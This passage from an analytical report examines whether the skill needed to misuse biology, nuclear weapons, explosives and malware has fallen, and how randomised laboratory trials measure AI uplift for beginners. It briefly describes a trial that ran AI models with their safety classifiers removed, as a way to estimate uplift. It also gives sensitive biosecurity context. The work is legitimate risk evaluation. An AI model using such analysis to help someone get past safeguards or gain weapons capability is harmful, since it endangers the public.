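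In both experiments the model supplied the judgement, and robots or trained scientists supplied the technique. Success was also easy to recognise, like the smoking wall in Collins's laser study, because the goal was to improve a number such as a cost or a count of bacterial colonies. A beginner whose experiment produces nothing at all has less information about what to change.

### What falling DNA prices measure

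The most widely quoted evidence that biology is getting easier is a set of price charts. Robert Carlson, then a research fellow in Berkeley, began collecting the figures in 2000 by phoning people and searching journal articles. People often compare the resulting charts, known as "Carlson curves", with Moore's law. *DNA synthesis cost data* (Carlson, 2022) gives the underlying figures, some of which appear below with the cost of a 1,000-base gene at each price.

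| Year | Price per base of a synthetic gene | Cost of a 1,000-base gene |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $25 | $25,000 |
| 2003 | $4 | $4,000 |
| 2007 | $0.50 | $500 |
| 2012 | $0.20 | $200 |
| 2017 | $0.02 | $20 |

The price fell by a factor of 1,250 in 18 years, halving about every 21 months. Other sources show a less steady decline. Jefferson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the price had more or less stagnated at around 30 cents since 2008, while Carlson's figure for 2014 is 15 cents. *Gene synthesis price, from the vendors' own pages*, an unsigned price tracker, listed four companies advertising between 7 and 15 cents in August 2026, several times Carlson's price for 2017. The sources may be measuring different prices, since large customers can often pay much less than the advertised price.

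Carlson himself warns against treating the curve as a law. Companies have often sold DNA for less than it cost to make, and many have gone bankrupt or merged into other firms. He expects prices might sometimes rise, because the surviving companies can no longer afford to lose money or because they face less competition.

Even a perfect price series would not measure skill. If a trained biologist and a beginner each ordered the same harmless gene in 1999 and again in 2017, both would pay $24,980 less the second time, but the beginner would know no more about how to use it. Cheap DNA does help beginners indirectly, because they can much more easily afford to try again after a mistake that wastes $20 of material than after one that wastes $25,000. But they learn from trying again only if they can tell that something went wrong and change it.

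Carlson's other curve shows how many DNA bases one person can synthesize in a day. That number rose roughly 160-fold, from about 15,000 in 1997 to 2.5 million in 2007. Like Hoffman's figures for soldiers' rate of fire, it measures output rather than skill. The curve has no newer points because the companies that now make most synthetic DNA use their own machines, which outsiders cannot easily assess.

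### Students, hobbyists and graduates

Analysts also point to the number of people without doctorates who now do genetic engineering. The best-known example is iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams design and build useful biological systems. In 2010 it attracted 118 teams from 26 countries. According to the Hoover Institution, the 2025 competition had 400 teams and 4,600 students from nearly 50 countries. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak give a figure of 7,500 students a year in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2026) notes that competitors include high-school students.

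Whichever number is right, it counts everyone who took part, whether or not they can do laboratory work. Teams usually get a lot of help from senior academics, and the members with biological training tend to do most of the experiments. Jefferson and colleagues quote a student who had hoped to get laboratory experience but gave up after a few weeks because the project did not leave enough time to learn the basics. A researcher who followed two other teams in 2009 saw many rounds of failed experiments, partly because the standard DNA parts that students were supposed to combine were often unreliable. The competition may have grown simply because more universities were willing to pay for a team.

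Membership figures similarly overstate activity in community laboratories, where amateurs share equipment. DIYbio, a network that amateur biologists founded in Massachusetts in 2008, had more than 2,000 members worldwide by 2014, but far fewer did experiments regularly. Members who attempted more sophisticated work were usually trained biologists working in their spare time.

A group of amateurs in Manchester compared a home-made PCR machine with an open-source kit and a university's commercial machine. They found that the hardest part was getting the samples into a gel with a micropipette, a hand-held tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced members said it had taken them weeks to learn to use it properly. The machines had made copying DNA routine, so the main remaining difficulty was a simple manual technique.

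Degree numbers are larger. Jia and colleagues cite an official estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Many of those graduates will have done little molecular work, since the category also covers subjects such as ecology. More importantly, they gained their skills through several years of training, so their number is not evidence that the work requires less skill than it used to.

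At the 2022 rate, American institutions would award about 2.6 million such degrees in twenty years, although some people would earn more than one. The number of people able to do a task can therefore grow a lot without any deskilling, and a security policy designed only for beginners would miss any risk the added people pose.

### Tucker's question and the sceptics' answer

Tucker's 2011 article outlined the dispute. Some scholars expected automation and commercial kits to open advanced techniques to people with only basic training. Among them, Mukunda, Oye and Mohr described synthetic biology, the attempt to make living things easier to engineer, as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Others, including Kathleen Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, thought these techniques would still require personal know-how, teamwork and suitable organisation.

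Tucker left open whether kits reduced the skill needed or only helped experienced scientists work faster. The same ambiguity makes AI-assisted cybercrime hard to interpret. Tucker also thought deskilling had affected some techniques but not others, so the important question was whether it would extend to the parts of the work that depended on tacit knowledge.

Deskilling may achieve little if it leaves some steps difficult. Suppose a harmless project has ten steps and a beginner has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is only 35 per cent. If nine steps became completely reliable but the beginner had a 5 per cent chance at the tenth, the project would succeed 5 per cent of the time. With the original 90 per cent chance at each step, if the beginner could spot each failure and retry the step once, the chance of success would rise from 35 to 90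 per cent. Success therefore depends heavily on whether people can recognise their mistakes and have time to correct them. Tucker doubted that people working in secret would have the stable conditions this requires.

He also gave a historical warning. From the 1920s to the 1950s, promoters of new plant-breeding techniques that used radium, X-rays and chemicals said that amateur gardeners would soon be able to use them. The techniques produced new roses and orchids, but the historian Helen Anne Curry found that the prediction about amateurs never came true. In 2007 the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted genetic-engineering kits for gardeners and biotechnology games for small children. He was not entirely wrong, since teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home, but most gardeners still buy roses that professionals bred.

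Both sides cite the same experiments. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook University reported making poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and in 2005, American government scientists reported reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Some security analysts took these results as evidence that terrorists would soon be able to do the same. Vogel interviewed the Stony Brook researchers and concluded that they had relied on skills, built over years of experience, that their published account left out. The experiments show what expert teams could do at the time, but they provide very little evidence about beginners, because none took part.

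Jefferson and colleagues call the deskilling of biology a "myth", meaning an assumption that people repeat without checking, rather than a falsehood. They mainly argue that professional laboratories were still struggling to engineer biology as the field's promoters described, so it made little sense to say that anybody could do it. They accept that standard parts and machines reduce the need for craft skill at some stages, but add that new methods can also require new skills. This is a strong objection to claims about 2014 but a weaker guide to 2026, because the student teams they describe were working around 2009 to 2011.

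They also noticed that the same scientists could benefit from both sides of the argument. If synthetic biology makes engineering life easy, it deserves both investment and worry. Both the promise and the threat are smaller if tacit knowledge still matters. Scientists therefore have a reason to stress how easy the work is when they want funding, and how difficult it is when they want to avoid regulation.

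Policymakers heard much more about how easy the work was than about the tacit knowledge it required. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, several influential reports on synthetic biology and security did not use the term "tacit knowledge" at all. By July 2014, a 2006 article that Tucker co-wrote, which did not mention the concept, had received 96 citations, while his 2011 article had received only five. Even allowing for the older article's five extra years, it received about 12 citations a year, compared with fewer than two for the newer one.

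### Interviews with former weapons scientists

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet state biological weapons programmes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she explains that skill in civilian biology did not transfer easily to weapons work. A Soviet facility that opened in the 1970s recruited excellent researchers from a nearby university, but they needed about five years to learn the work, even with specialists from another facility to train them. The American programme started without such specialists, and its former members told her they took about two decades to feel they knew enough.

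The difference between five years and twenty fits the idea that copying is faster than inventing, particularly with a teacher. But these are the times needed to meet a government's military requirements, which may take far more skill than causing some smaller harm. The programmes also used older tools. The interviews are therefore good evidence that scientific talent is not enough for a large programme, but much weaker evidence about what a small group could do now.

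When she asked one Russian scientist whether a terrorist group could make a weapon, he first said it would be easy. But when she asked him to go through the work from beginning to end, he kept thinking of things the group would have to know, and he concluded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

This suggests that experts underestimate how much they know when they answer quickly. Their second answer may also be wrong, because people asked to think of obstacles will generally find some. Neither answer included an estimate of how often a beginner would succeed.

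### Is inexperience a good safeguard?

The opposing case has become more forceful since AI models began to give detailed scientific advice. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments should stop assuming that tacit knowledge will keep untrained people from making biological weapons. They divide what people call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and propose that an AI model could put guidance on each into words.

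Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains the view that know-how stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. On this view, if a model can describe how to do something, the skill was never a tacit barrier. For Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, some know-how is tacit because people don't realize they have it and so cannot describe it. Both views could be right about different skills.

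Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training, worked alone, learned largely from online sources and solved problems as they came up. His case counts against the view that a beginner always needs a teacher. However, Brent and McKelvey chose someone who succeeded, and Kenney found that other bombers with similar information failed. Breivik also seems to have acquired know-how through long practice, so his case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn the skill alone, not that the work takes no skill. His work also involved chemistry, and living material can be less predictable than chemicals.

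Jia and colleagues at SecureBio accept that tacit knowledge exists but object to treating everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing an unexplained failure as a single barrier. They sort general laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn.

| Laboratory skill | Time to acquire, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
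| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The scale is useful because it separates technique from judgement, and the little independent evidence available is consistent with it. The Manchester amateurs needed weeks to learn pipetting without formal training, which fits the first row. Jefferson and colleagues had used the same amateurs to show that laboratory work is hard. Both sides therefore roughly accept that basic technique takes a few weeks to learn, but they differ on whether that is a long time.

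But the times are expert estimates rather than measurements. SecureBio's scientists have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so they are well placed to estimate how long students take, but less so for someone with no teacher. The scale also does not specify how reliably someone must perform a skill to have acquired it, or how many learners give up first. A 2025 trial that put beginners in a laboratory and counted their successes provides more direct evidence.

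Jia and colleagues conclude from the scale that inexperience is a weak safeguard. Their conclusion also depends on the premise that some serious misuse would require only skills that people learn quickly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects that premise because she considers a weapons programme as a whole, which requires somebody to coordinate many kinds of expertise. The disagreement, which nobody can safely settle by experiment, is partly about which harm each side has in mind, as it was among Kenney's interviewees.

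*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs in 2026, responds to this line of argument. It describes a Soviet attempt to produce an existing weapon at a new facility in Kazakhstan. The staff had detailed instructions and samples, but could not produce the weapon until some of its original designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site then took another three years, and the whole effort took five. Like the physicists in Collins's sapphire case, the staff were professionals with equipment, which makes their difficulty more striking, but they were trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale.

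Her objection to AI help is that beginners cannot tell whether the advice is right. She adds that even perfect instructions would not give them manual skill or teach them to adjust for local conditions. The first point resembles what Kenney's explosives expert said about online recipes. It was a good point when models made frequent mistakes, but it matters less as their advice improves and beginners have fewer errors to catch. Better advice does less to weaken the second point. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, similarly argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors rather than by reading. But an AI adviser that answers questions after every failed attempt is closer to a mentor than a manual is, even though it can't physically demonstrate a technique.

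Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends judging a technology by its effect on a whole weapons programme rather than on one stage. She would start by making expertise harder to acquire, through export controls and international inspections, rather than by regulating new technology. She also wants researchers to observe what scientists can actually do with AI. In NC State's *The Devil’s in the Details*, Vogel had already found that outsiders knew surprisingly little about the everyday laboratory work of synthetic biology, though she did not think terrorists were ready to exploit it. Jia and colleagues would probably agree about the need for observation, since their scale could be tested in any teaching laboratory.

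### RAND's tests of AI agents

In 2026, RAND published two tests of whether AI agents can do some of the specialist's computer work. In one, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven agents could choose and operate software that normally requires expertise in biology. The agents could do many of the first steps. They were good at naming a suitable tool for a given function but less accurate when the question described a realistic research scenario, and most were not fully consistent in operating the software.

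The other test, RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), examined whether eight AI models could design pieces of DNA, use a benchtop synthesiser and write laboratory procedures. Performance varied, but every model produced a biologically coherent design in at least some attempts. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), the most recent models were much more reliable than those from a few months earlier.

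These results suggest that AI is reducing the expertise needed for some computer work in biology, and developers have released stronger models since. They do not show how much skill a person still needs, because neither test compared beginners who had an agent with similar beginners who did not. An agent that completes a task half the time may be of little use to someone who cannot tell when it has failed. It probably helps specialists more, because they could check the output and discard the failures.

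### Estimates for technique and judgement

In the mid-1980s, copying a stretch of DNA required research training. An untrained adult with a kit, an equipped laboratory and a supervisor now probably has a better than even chance of doing it within a few weeks. The skill threshold for routine techniques like this has almost certainly fallen a long way. The estimate of a few weeks merits moderate confidence, because it comes from teachers' experience and a handful of amateurs. Without a supervisor, it would probably take a month or two, and more people would give up.

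Expert judgement has changed much less. Without AI, a person probably still needs years of practice to have an even chance of working out why an unfamiliar experiment keeps failing. With a current AI model, they may need less, since models can now plan experiments and learn from the results in well-equipped laboratories. How much less is very uncertain, because the published demonstrations relied on skilled staff or dealt only with computer work. Neither estimate measures the skill needed for misuse, which would also depend on the harm in question and on everything else a person would have to get right.

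## Comparing the cases, including technologies that stayed hard

Firearms, explosives, malware and benchtop biology all became easier in some respect, but this is weak evidence of a general trend. Writers discuss these four technologies largely because people think they became easier to misuse. Because of this selection bias, the four cases would tend to show a fall in the skill needed whether such falls are common or very rare.

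The best remedy would be to list every technology that looked dangerous in a past year, such as 1950, and follow each one to the present, including those nobody writes about now. Nobody seems to have done this. *Designing Danger* (Ackerman, 2016) introduces a more modest series of case studies, which compares difficult engineering projects by violent groups across several technologies and periods. According to START, the terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland where Ackerman worked, "at least a subset" of the groups managed impressive engineering while hiding from the security forces. This is good evidence that such groups can sometimes do difficult technical work. But the series includes only groups that started a project, so it cannot show how many others considered one and gave up.

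Old forecasts provide another check, because forecasters chose their technologies before anyone knew the outcome. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). There are nine today. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that several senior public figures and political scientists later predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No such attack has killed thousands of people.

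These forecasts were about more than skill. Several governments that could probably have built nuclear weapons decided not to, and a warning can prompt precautions that prevent what it predicts. But anyone who counts dynamite as a case where the fears came true should count these forecasts too.

Nuclear weapons and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo are the usual counterexamples to deskilling. Writers choose these cases because they fit that argument, so the cases also suffer from selection bias. They can show that deskilling is not universal or complete, but not how common it is.

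### Three physicists and a paper design

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a secret test of whether newcomers could design a nuclear weapon using only published information. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown "nth" country that might get the bomb next. Two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The verdict was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

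The Livermore laboratory took unusual care to keep tacit knowledge from reaching the three physicists. The committee of insiders that oversaw the project communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give anything away. Collins's laser builders succeeded only after contact with people who already had a working laser, but the Livermore physicists succeeded without such contact, which is evidence that newcomers can sometimes do without it.

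They were not beginners, however. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited their report, suggested that they could not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three also knew that a bomb was possible, which scientists in the Second World War had not known, and had much more published research to read.

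More importantly, they produced a design and never built anything. The National Security Archive still considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to getting a weapon. By 1967, designing a nuclear weapon had become much easier, at least for excellent physicists, but the weapon itself remained out of reach for most governments, let alone individuals. Testing only one stage in another field could be just as misleading about the whole process.

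Some nuclear knowledge may also disappear if no one passes it on. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designers depend on know-how they teach one another in person. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

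Their evidence comes from the history of how the weapons spread and from designers' recollections. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the work on the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and much of their work was on engineering problems that were harder than the physicists had foreseen. Wigner later won a Nobel Prize, so his mistake is another reason to be cautious about experts' quick estimates of difficulty.

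In the Nth Country Experiment, three outsiders at Livermore produced a credible bomb design without learning from a designer. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because the three physicists only had to satisfy expert reviewers on paper, while the staff at Los Alamos had to make a bomb that worked. Comparing three people with several thousand therefore greatly exaggerates how much easier the whole job had become. Frank himself thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to pass on.

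MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is hard to test while the main nuclear powers still employ weapons designers. They are probably right that some know-how would disappear, but nobody knows how long a capable government would need to recover it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

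### Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult whose members included trained scientists, tried to develop several kinds of weapon in the 1990s. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 people and injured many more, but the cult had wanted to kill on a far larger scale.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that the cult failed to create a biological weapon capable of mass casualties despite its impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) studied the cult's nuclear and chemical projects and blame its fantastical thinking, the limits its ideology placed on the work, and its capricious leaders. Rosenau similarly thought that a paranoid and sometimes violent cult was poorly suited to sound scientific judgement.

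If these explanations are right, Aum is weaker evidence about skill than people often assume. A better-run group with the same scientists might have achieved more. The case still shows that money and scientific training are not enough, which fits what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley heard from former weapons scientists in state programmes.

Other writers find the case more alarming. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* argues that the cult could have killed tens of thousands with perhaps a little more time or luck. Nobody can test that claim, and "a little" assumes that the cult was close to success. A narrower worry about persistence has better support. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* calls the cult's biological programme the most extensive yet found outside a government, and concludes that repeated failure did not deter its leaders.

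Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult for a report published by the American think tank CNAS (2011). The columnist David Ignatius summed up their message as a game of Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded. Taken literally, this gives each group a one in six chance of success. The first five groups would then all fail about 40 per cent of the time, so one cult's failure provides little reassurance about the next.

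### The four cases side by side

The table below gives the estimates for the four main cases. Its last column uses the distinction between inventing, copying, operating and misusing a technology. Inventing does not appear there because people invent a technology only once, so the skill it took cannot fall afterwards.

| Task | Measure | Dates | Change in the skill threshold | Confidence | Skill that fell |
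|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms: load a gun and hit a nearby target | Training time | About 1600 to today | Fell from some weeks to less than a day | Very high for the fall, low for its size | Operating |
| Firearms: make a gun that fires | Training, and one timed test | 1600s to early 2020s | Fell from a trained metalworker to at least some kit buyers | High for the fall, low for its size | Copying |
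| Explosives: set off a high explosive | Estimated training | 1860 to 1900 | Fell from some of a chemist's skill to perhaps a few days | Very high for the fall, low for its size | Operating |
| Explosives: carry out a bombing without being able to buy an explosive | Interviews and known plots | 1900 to today | Probably rose, then fell somewhat | Moderate for today's level, low for the change | Copying, perhaps a little |
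| Malware: make a working virus | Training, and one reported time | 1990 to 2001 | Fell from a programmer to a kit user with a few hours | Very high for the fall, low for its size | Copying |
| Malware: break into at least one of many poorly protected systems | Success rate | Late 1990s to late 2026 | Unknown, though about 10 per cent of attempts in one small sample now succeed | Moderate for today's level, low for the change | Misusing, if any |
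| Biology: copy a stretch of DNA | Training time | Mid-1980s to 2026 | Fell from research training to a few weeks with a kit and a supervisor | Very high for the fall, moderate for its size | Operating |
| Biology: find out why an unfamiliar experiment keeps failing | Expert estimates | Mid-1980s to 2026 | Little change without AI, unknown with it | Low | None clearly |

Only two of the eight tasks, the bombing and the break-in, are misuse in themselves, and neither has a reliable starting figure. All the declines in required skill that merit high confidence are in operating or copying, and they matter for misuse only to the extent that operating or copying was the hard part. For example, learning to shoot removes most of the difficulty of shooting somebody at close range, but copying a stretch of DNA, a routine step in thousands of harmless projects, brings a person little closer to causing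 harm.

The firearms estimates may soon need revising for Europe. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on combating firearms trafficking and other firearms-related offences* (2026), a negotiating text that ministers approved on 4 December, calls illegal manufacture from digital blueprints "an increasingly important source of firearms" for organised crime and terrorism. As with the counts of ghost guns, this could be true even if printing a gun has not become easier.

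### Who does the work instead

In every case where the skill needed for misuse clearly fell, someone else had taken over work that the user once did. This happened in several ways, some of which left the user with more to do than others.

A written procedure, such as de Gheyn's musket drawings, gives the order of the steps but leaves all the practice to the reader. Standard parts remove the job of shaping and fitting each piece, so the user only has to assemble them. The user of a finished product, such as dynamite or a PCR machine, only has to operate it. With a paid service, such as commercial DNA synthesis or a rented exploit kit, the user does not even have to run the equipment, but must know what to ask for and relies on the supplier to keep the service running. Advice from an AI model is the newest of these aids and, unlike a manual, can respond to the mistake a person has just made.

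Finished products and services seem to have lowered the threshold much more than written procedures did. Explosives are the best comparison because both kinds of help were available for the same purpose. Dynamite let quarrymen who knew no chemistry use a high explosive within about thirty years, but after more than a century of written instructions, an untrained person working alone is still unlikely to carry out a bombing as planned. The comparison is inexact because a bombing involves more than setting off an explosive, but it suggests that analysts should worry more about how much of the work an untrained person can get someone else to do than about how much has been published.

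The skill has usually moved to a supplier rather than disappeared, as it moved to the toolmakers who made interchangeable musket parts possible. Suppliers can raise their prices, go bankrupt or go to prison, and governments can regulate them. A product or service can therefore greatly reduce the skill users need but still be easier to withdraw than a page of instructions, which anybody can keep and copy.

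### Controls that raised the threshold again

Controls on sales can raise the skill needed to misuse a technology by taking away help that people could otherwise buy. California's laws probably did this for home-made guns. Controls on explosive precursors, exploit kits and DNA orders are other examples, though the evidence for them varies widely.

Explosive precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives. The European Union has restricted the public's access to some of them since September 2014. In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), 12 national authorities, or 70 per cent of those that had reported on the rules, thought precursors had become noticeably less available to the public. That implies only about 17 replies from 28 member states, and the authorities were judging rules they enforced. In a separate survey of interested parties,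 94 per cent thought the rules had reduced availability at least to some extent, which could include even a slight reduction.

The Commission also found that people were still misusing precursors to make explosives, and that deaths in bombings in the EU had risen sharply in 2015 and 2016. This does not mean that the rules failed, because a few large attacks can dominate a yearly death toll, and there might have been more attacks without the rules. Sellers also reported more suspicious purchases, which the Commission attributes partly to greater awareness among sellers. The evaluation does not count people who tried to make an explosive and gave up because they could not buy what they needed. The rules probably made explosives harder to make for some people, but nobody has measured by how much.

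The US National Academies' *New Report Calls for Greater Oversight of Precursor Chemicals* (2017) is similarly cautious. Its committee compared a ban on sales to the public, a licence, a register of purchases, and more training and reporting by sellers. It found no best option, though it said it had lacked the time and resources for a detailed analysis. It recommended covering several chemicals together, because terrorists had responded to past controls on a single chemical by using others. Such substitution limits how far any one control can raise the threshold. The European Commission has since held a public consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, on how well its rules work.

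Exploit kits, which criminals rented to infect visitors to web pages, provide a clearer example because security companies counted attacks before and after the police acted. In June 2016 Russian police arrested about 50 people whom investigators linked to Angler, then the leading kit. Angler disappeared within a week, according to Biasini, a researcher at the security company Cisco Talos. Exploit kit attacks on customers of another company, Trend Micro, fell by about two-thirds, from 27 million in 2015 to 8.8 million in 2016, as reported in Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically*.

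The arrests had such a large effect partly because so few people supplied the kits. Four kits accounted for nearly all exploit-kit activity at the end of 2015, according to Proofpoint's *Where Have All Exploit Kits Gone*. Their customers had never needed to learn how the exploits worked, so most probably could not have replaced the service themselves.

But arrests are unlikely to explain the whole decline. Security Affairs reported a 96 per cent drop in kit traffic measured from early April, two months before the arrests, so part of the drop may have preceded them. Some customers moved to rival kits, whose traffic jumped. After police arrested the creator of Blackhole, an earlier leading kit, in 2013, Angler took its place and the business was thriving again by 2015. *The Decline of Exploit Kits*, a study from Imperial College London, nevertheless credits arrests with ending the growth of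 exploit kits.

No lasting replacement appeared after 2016, most likely because browsers became safer. They increasingly updated themselves and dropped the add-ons that many exploits depended on, so a new kit had fewer computers to infect. The arrests removed the suppliers, and safer browsers made replacing them less profitable. Palo Alto Networks' *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* reports that one remaining kit, Rig, declined further from April 2017 after two large criminal campaigns stopped using kits. The criminals behind those campaigns may have switched to other methods. It became harder for an unskilled person to infect people through a web page, but not necessarily to make money from computer crime.

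DNA screening has the least public evidence behind it. In 2009 several large suppliers of synthetic DNA agreed to screen customers and check their orders against the sequences of dangerous organisms, and the US government published voluntary guidance the following year. A customer whose order is refused needs more skill, because they lose the help of commercial synthesis. The logic is sound, but there is no public count of would-be attackers whom screening stopped. A count of refused orders would be a poor substitute, because many could come from legitimate researchers and it would miss people who were deterred from ordering at all.

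### Does one curve fit?

A single curve would fit different technologies only if the skill needed fell at a similar rate in each. A rough calculation can test this for the three tasks whose training times fell most clearly. The hours below are assumptions consistent with the earlier estimates, counting a week of full-time training as 40 hours.

| Task | Assumed training at the start | Assumed training at the end | Period | Time for the training needed to halve |
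|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load a gun and hit a nearby target | 160 hours | 4 hours | 1600 to 1900 | About 56 years |
| Copy a stretch of DNA | 4,000 hours | 120 hours | 1985 to 2025 | About 8 years |
| Make a working virus | 500 hours | 4 hours | 1990 to 2001 | About 19 months |

The fastest rate is about 35 times the slowest. Doubling or halving any of the assumed hours changes these rates somewhat but leaves them far from equal. Diagnosing an unfamiliar laboratory failure would be a fourth case, with a rate close to zero, at least without AI.

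Applying one technology's rate of decline to another can therefore produce absurd results. If the training needed to copy DNA had halved every 19 months since 1985, as it did for computer viruses between 1990 and 2001, that training would now take less than a second. Underestimating the rate is more dangerous. Someone who used the rate for firearms to predict malware in 1990 would have expected learning to make a virus to take almost as long in 2001, and would have been unprepared for a kit that cut the time to an afternoon.

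Even within one technology, the skill needed probably didn't fall as smoothly as the halving times imply. An analyst can draw a steady curve through any two points. The skill needed to make a virus dropped suddenly for anyone who got a good kit, and most of the improvement in firearms had happened by 1900. The skill needed to misuse explosives fell, then probably rose for people who could no longer buy them, whereas a curve through the figures for 1860 and 1900 would have predicted a continued decline.

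The skill needed for misuse falls at different rates because the technologies differ. People can copy software for almost nothing and usually retry a failed attack at once, but they can't do the same with an experiment or a bomb. Mining companies paid for safer explosives and medical laboratories paid for simpler ways to copy DNA, while there has been hardly any demand outside governments for nuclear weapons that are easier to build. Governments can also find and regulate some suppliers more easily than others. An analyst can use an older case to identify what might reduce the skill needed to misuse a new technology, but still has to measure how far and how fast that skill falls in the new case.

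This is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's line as a literal claim of steady decline across all technologies. The record better fits the weaker claim that technical tasks tend to become easier when many legitimate users will pay for that. This weaker claim doesn't specify a fixed rate, and it doesn't affect Bostrom's hypothesis.

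## Testing AI assistance at the laboratory bench

Historical cases rarely show how much one kind of help lowered the skill threshold, because tools, prices, training and motives usually changed at the same time. A randomised trial changes only one of them, and it counts the people who fail as well as those who succeed. Uplift is the improvement in performance that access to an AI model gives, and a trial measures it by comparing the success rates of beginners who have the model and similar beginners who don't.

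A trial also specifies the task, the people, the help they get and the date, which historical accounts often leave vague. But it measures the chance of success at one level of skill, not the skill threshold. If just over half of beginners succeed, the threshold for an even chance is about a beginner's level or lower. If one beginner in twenty succeeds, the threshold is higher. Only a trial that included more experienced people could show how much higher.

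Trials of this sort in real laboratories are rare. The largest public one comes from Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots). Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a ten-person pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

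### Who takes part and what they may use

Active Site defined a novice as an adult with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques that the trial tested. The 153 people it recruited around Boston typically scored 3 or 4 out of 30 on a survey of such experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100.

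Reasoning ability seems to have mattered more than the small differences in experience. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on reasoning had nearly double the odds of successfully growing cells, while prior laboratory experience made no detectable difference. Hong and colleagues ran this analysis only for that task. Success rates would therefore probably be lower among the general public, with or without AI. But the participants worked for an hourly wage and a bonus, and someone with a serious motive might persist longer.

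The control group's resources matter just as much, because a trial measures AI against whatever that group has. A chatbot would look far more useful if the control group had nothing than if it had a search engine. Active Site let both groups use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, so its trial measures what AI adds to the rest of the internet. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging. These rules kept outside experts from helping, but also removed a kind of help a real beginner could easily seek.

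Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so Active Site had to block these as well as chatbots to keep AI away from the internet-only control group. Four of the group's 76 members still admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. As AI use becomes more common, an internet-only group will be harder to maintain and will resemble fewer real beginners.

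Researchers must also decide whether to leave the models' safeguards on. A trial with safeguards measures what an ordinary user can get from a product, while a trial without them comes closer to measuring what the model could contribute if somebody bypassed or removed them. Active Site's participants used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain much of the result. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned, so the groups did not differ in training.

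### Choosing a task and judging success

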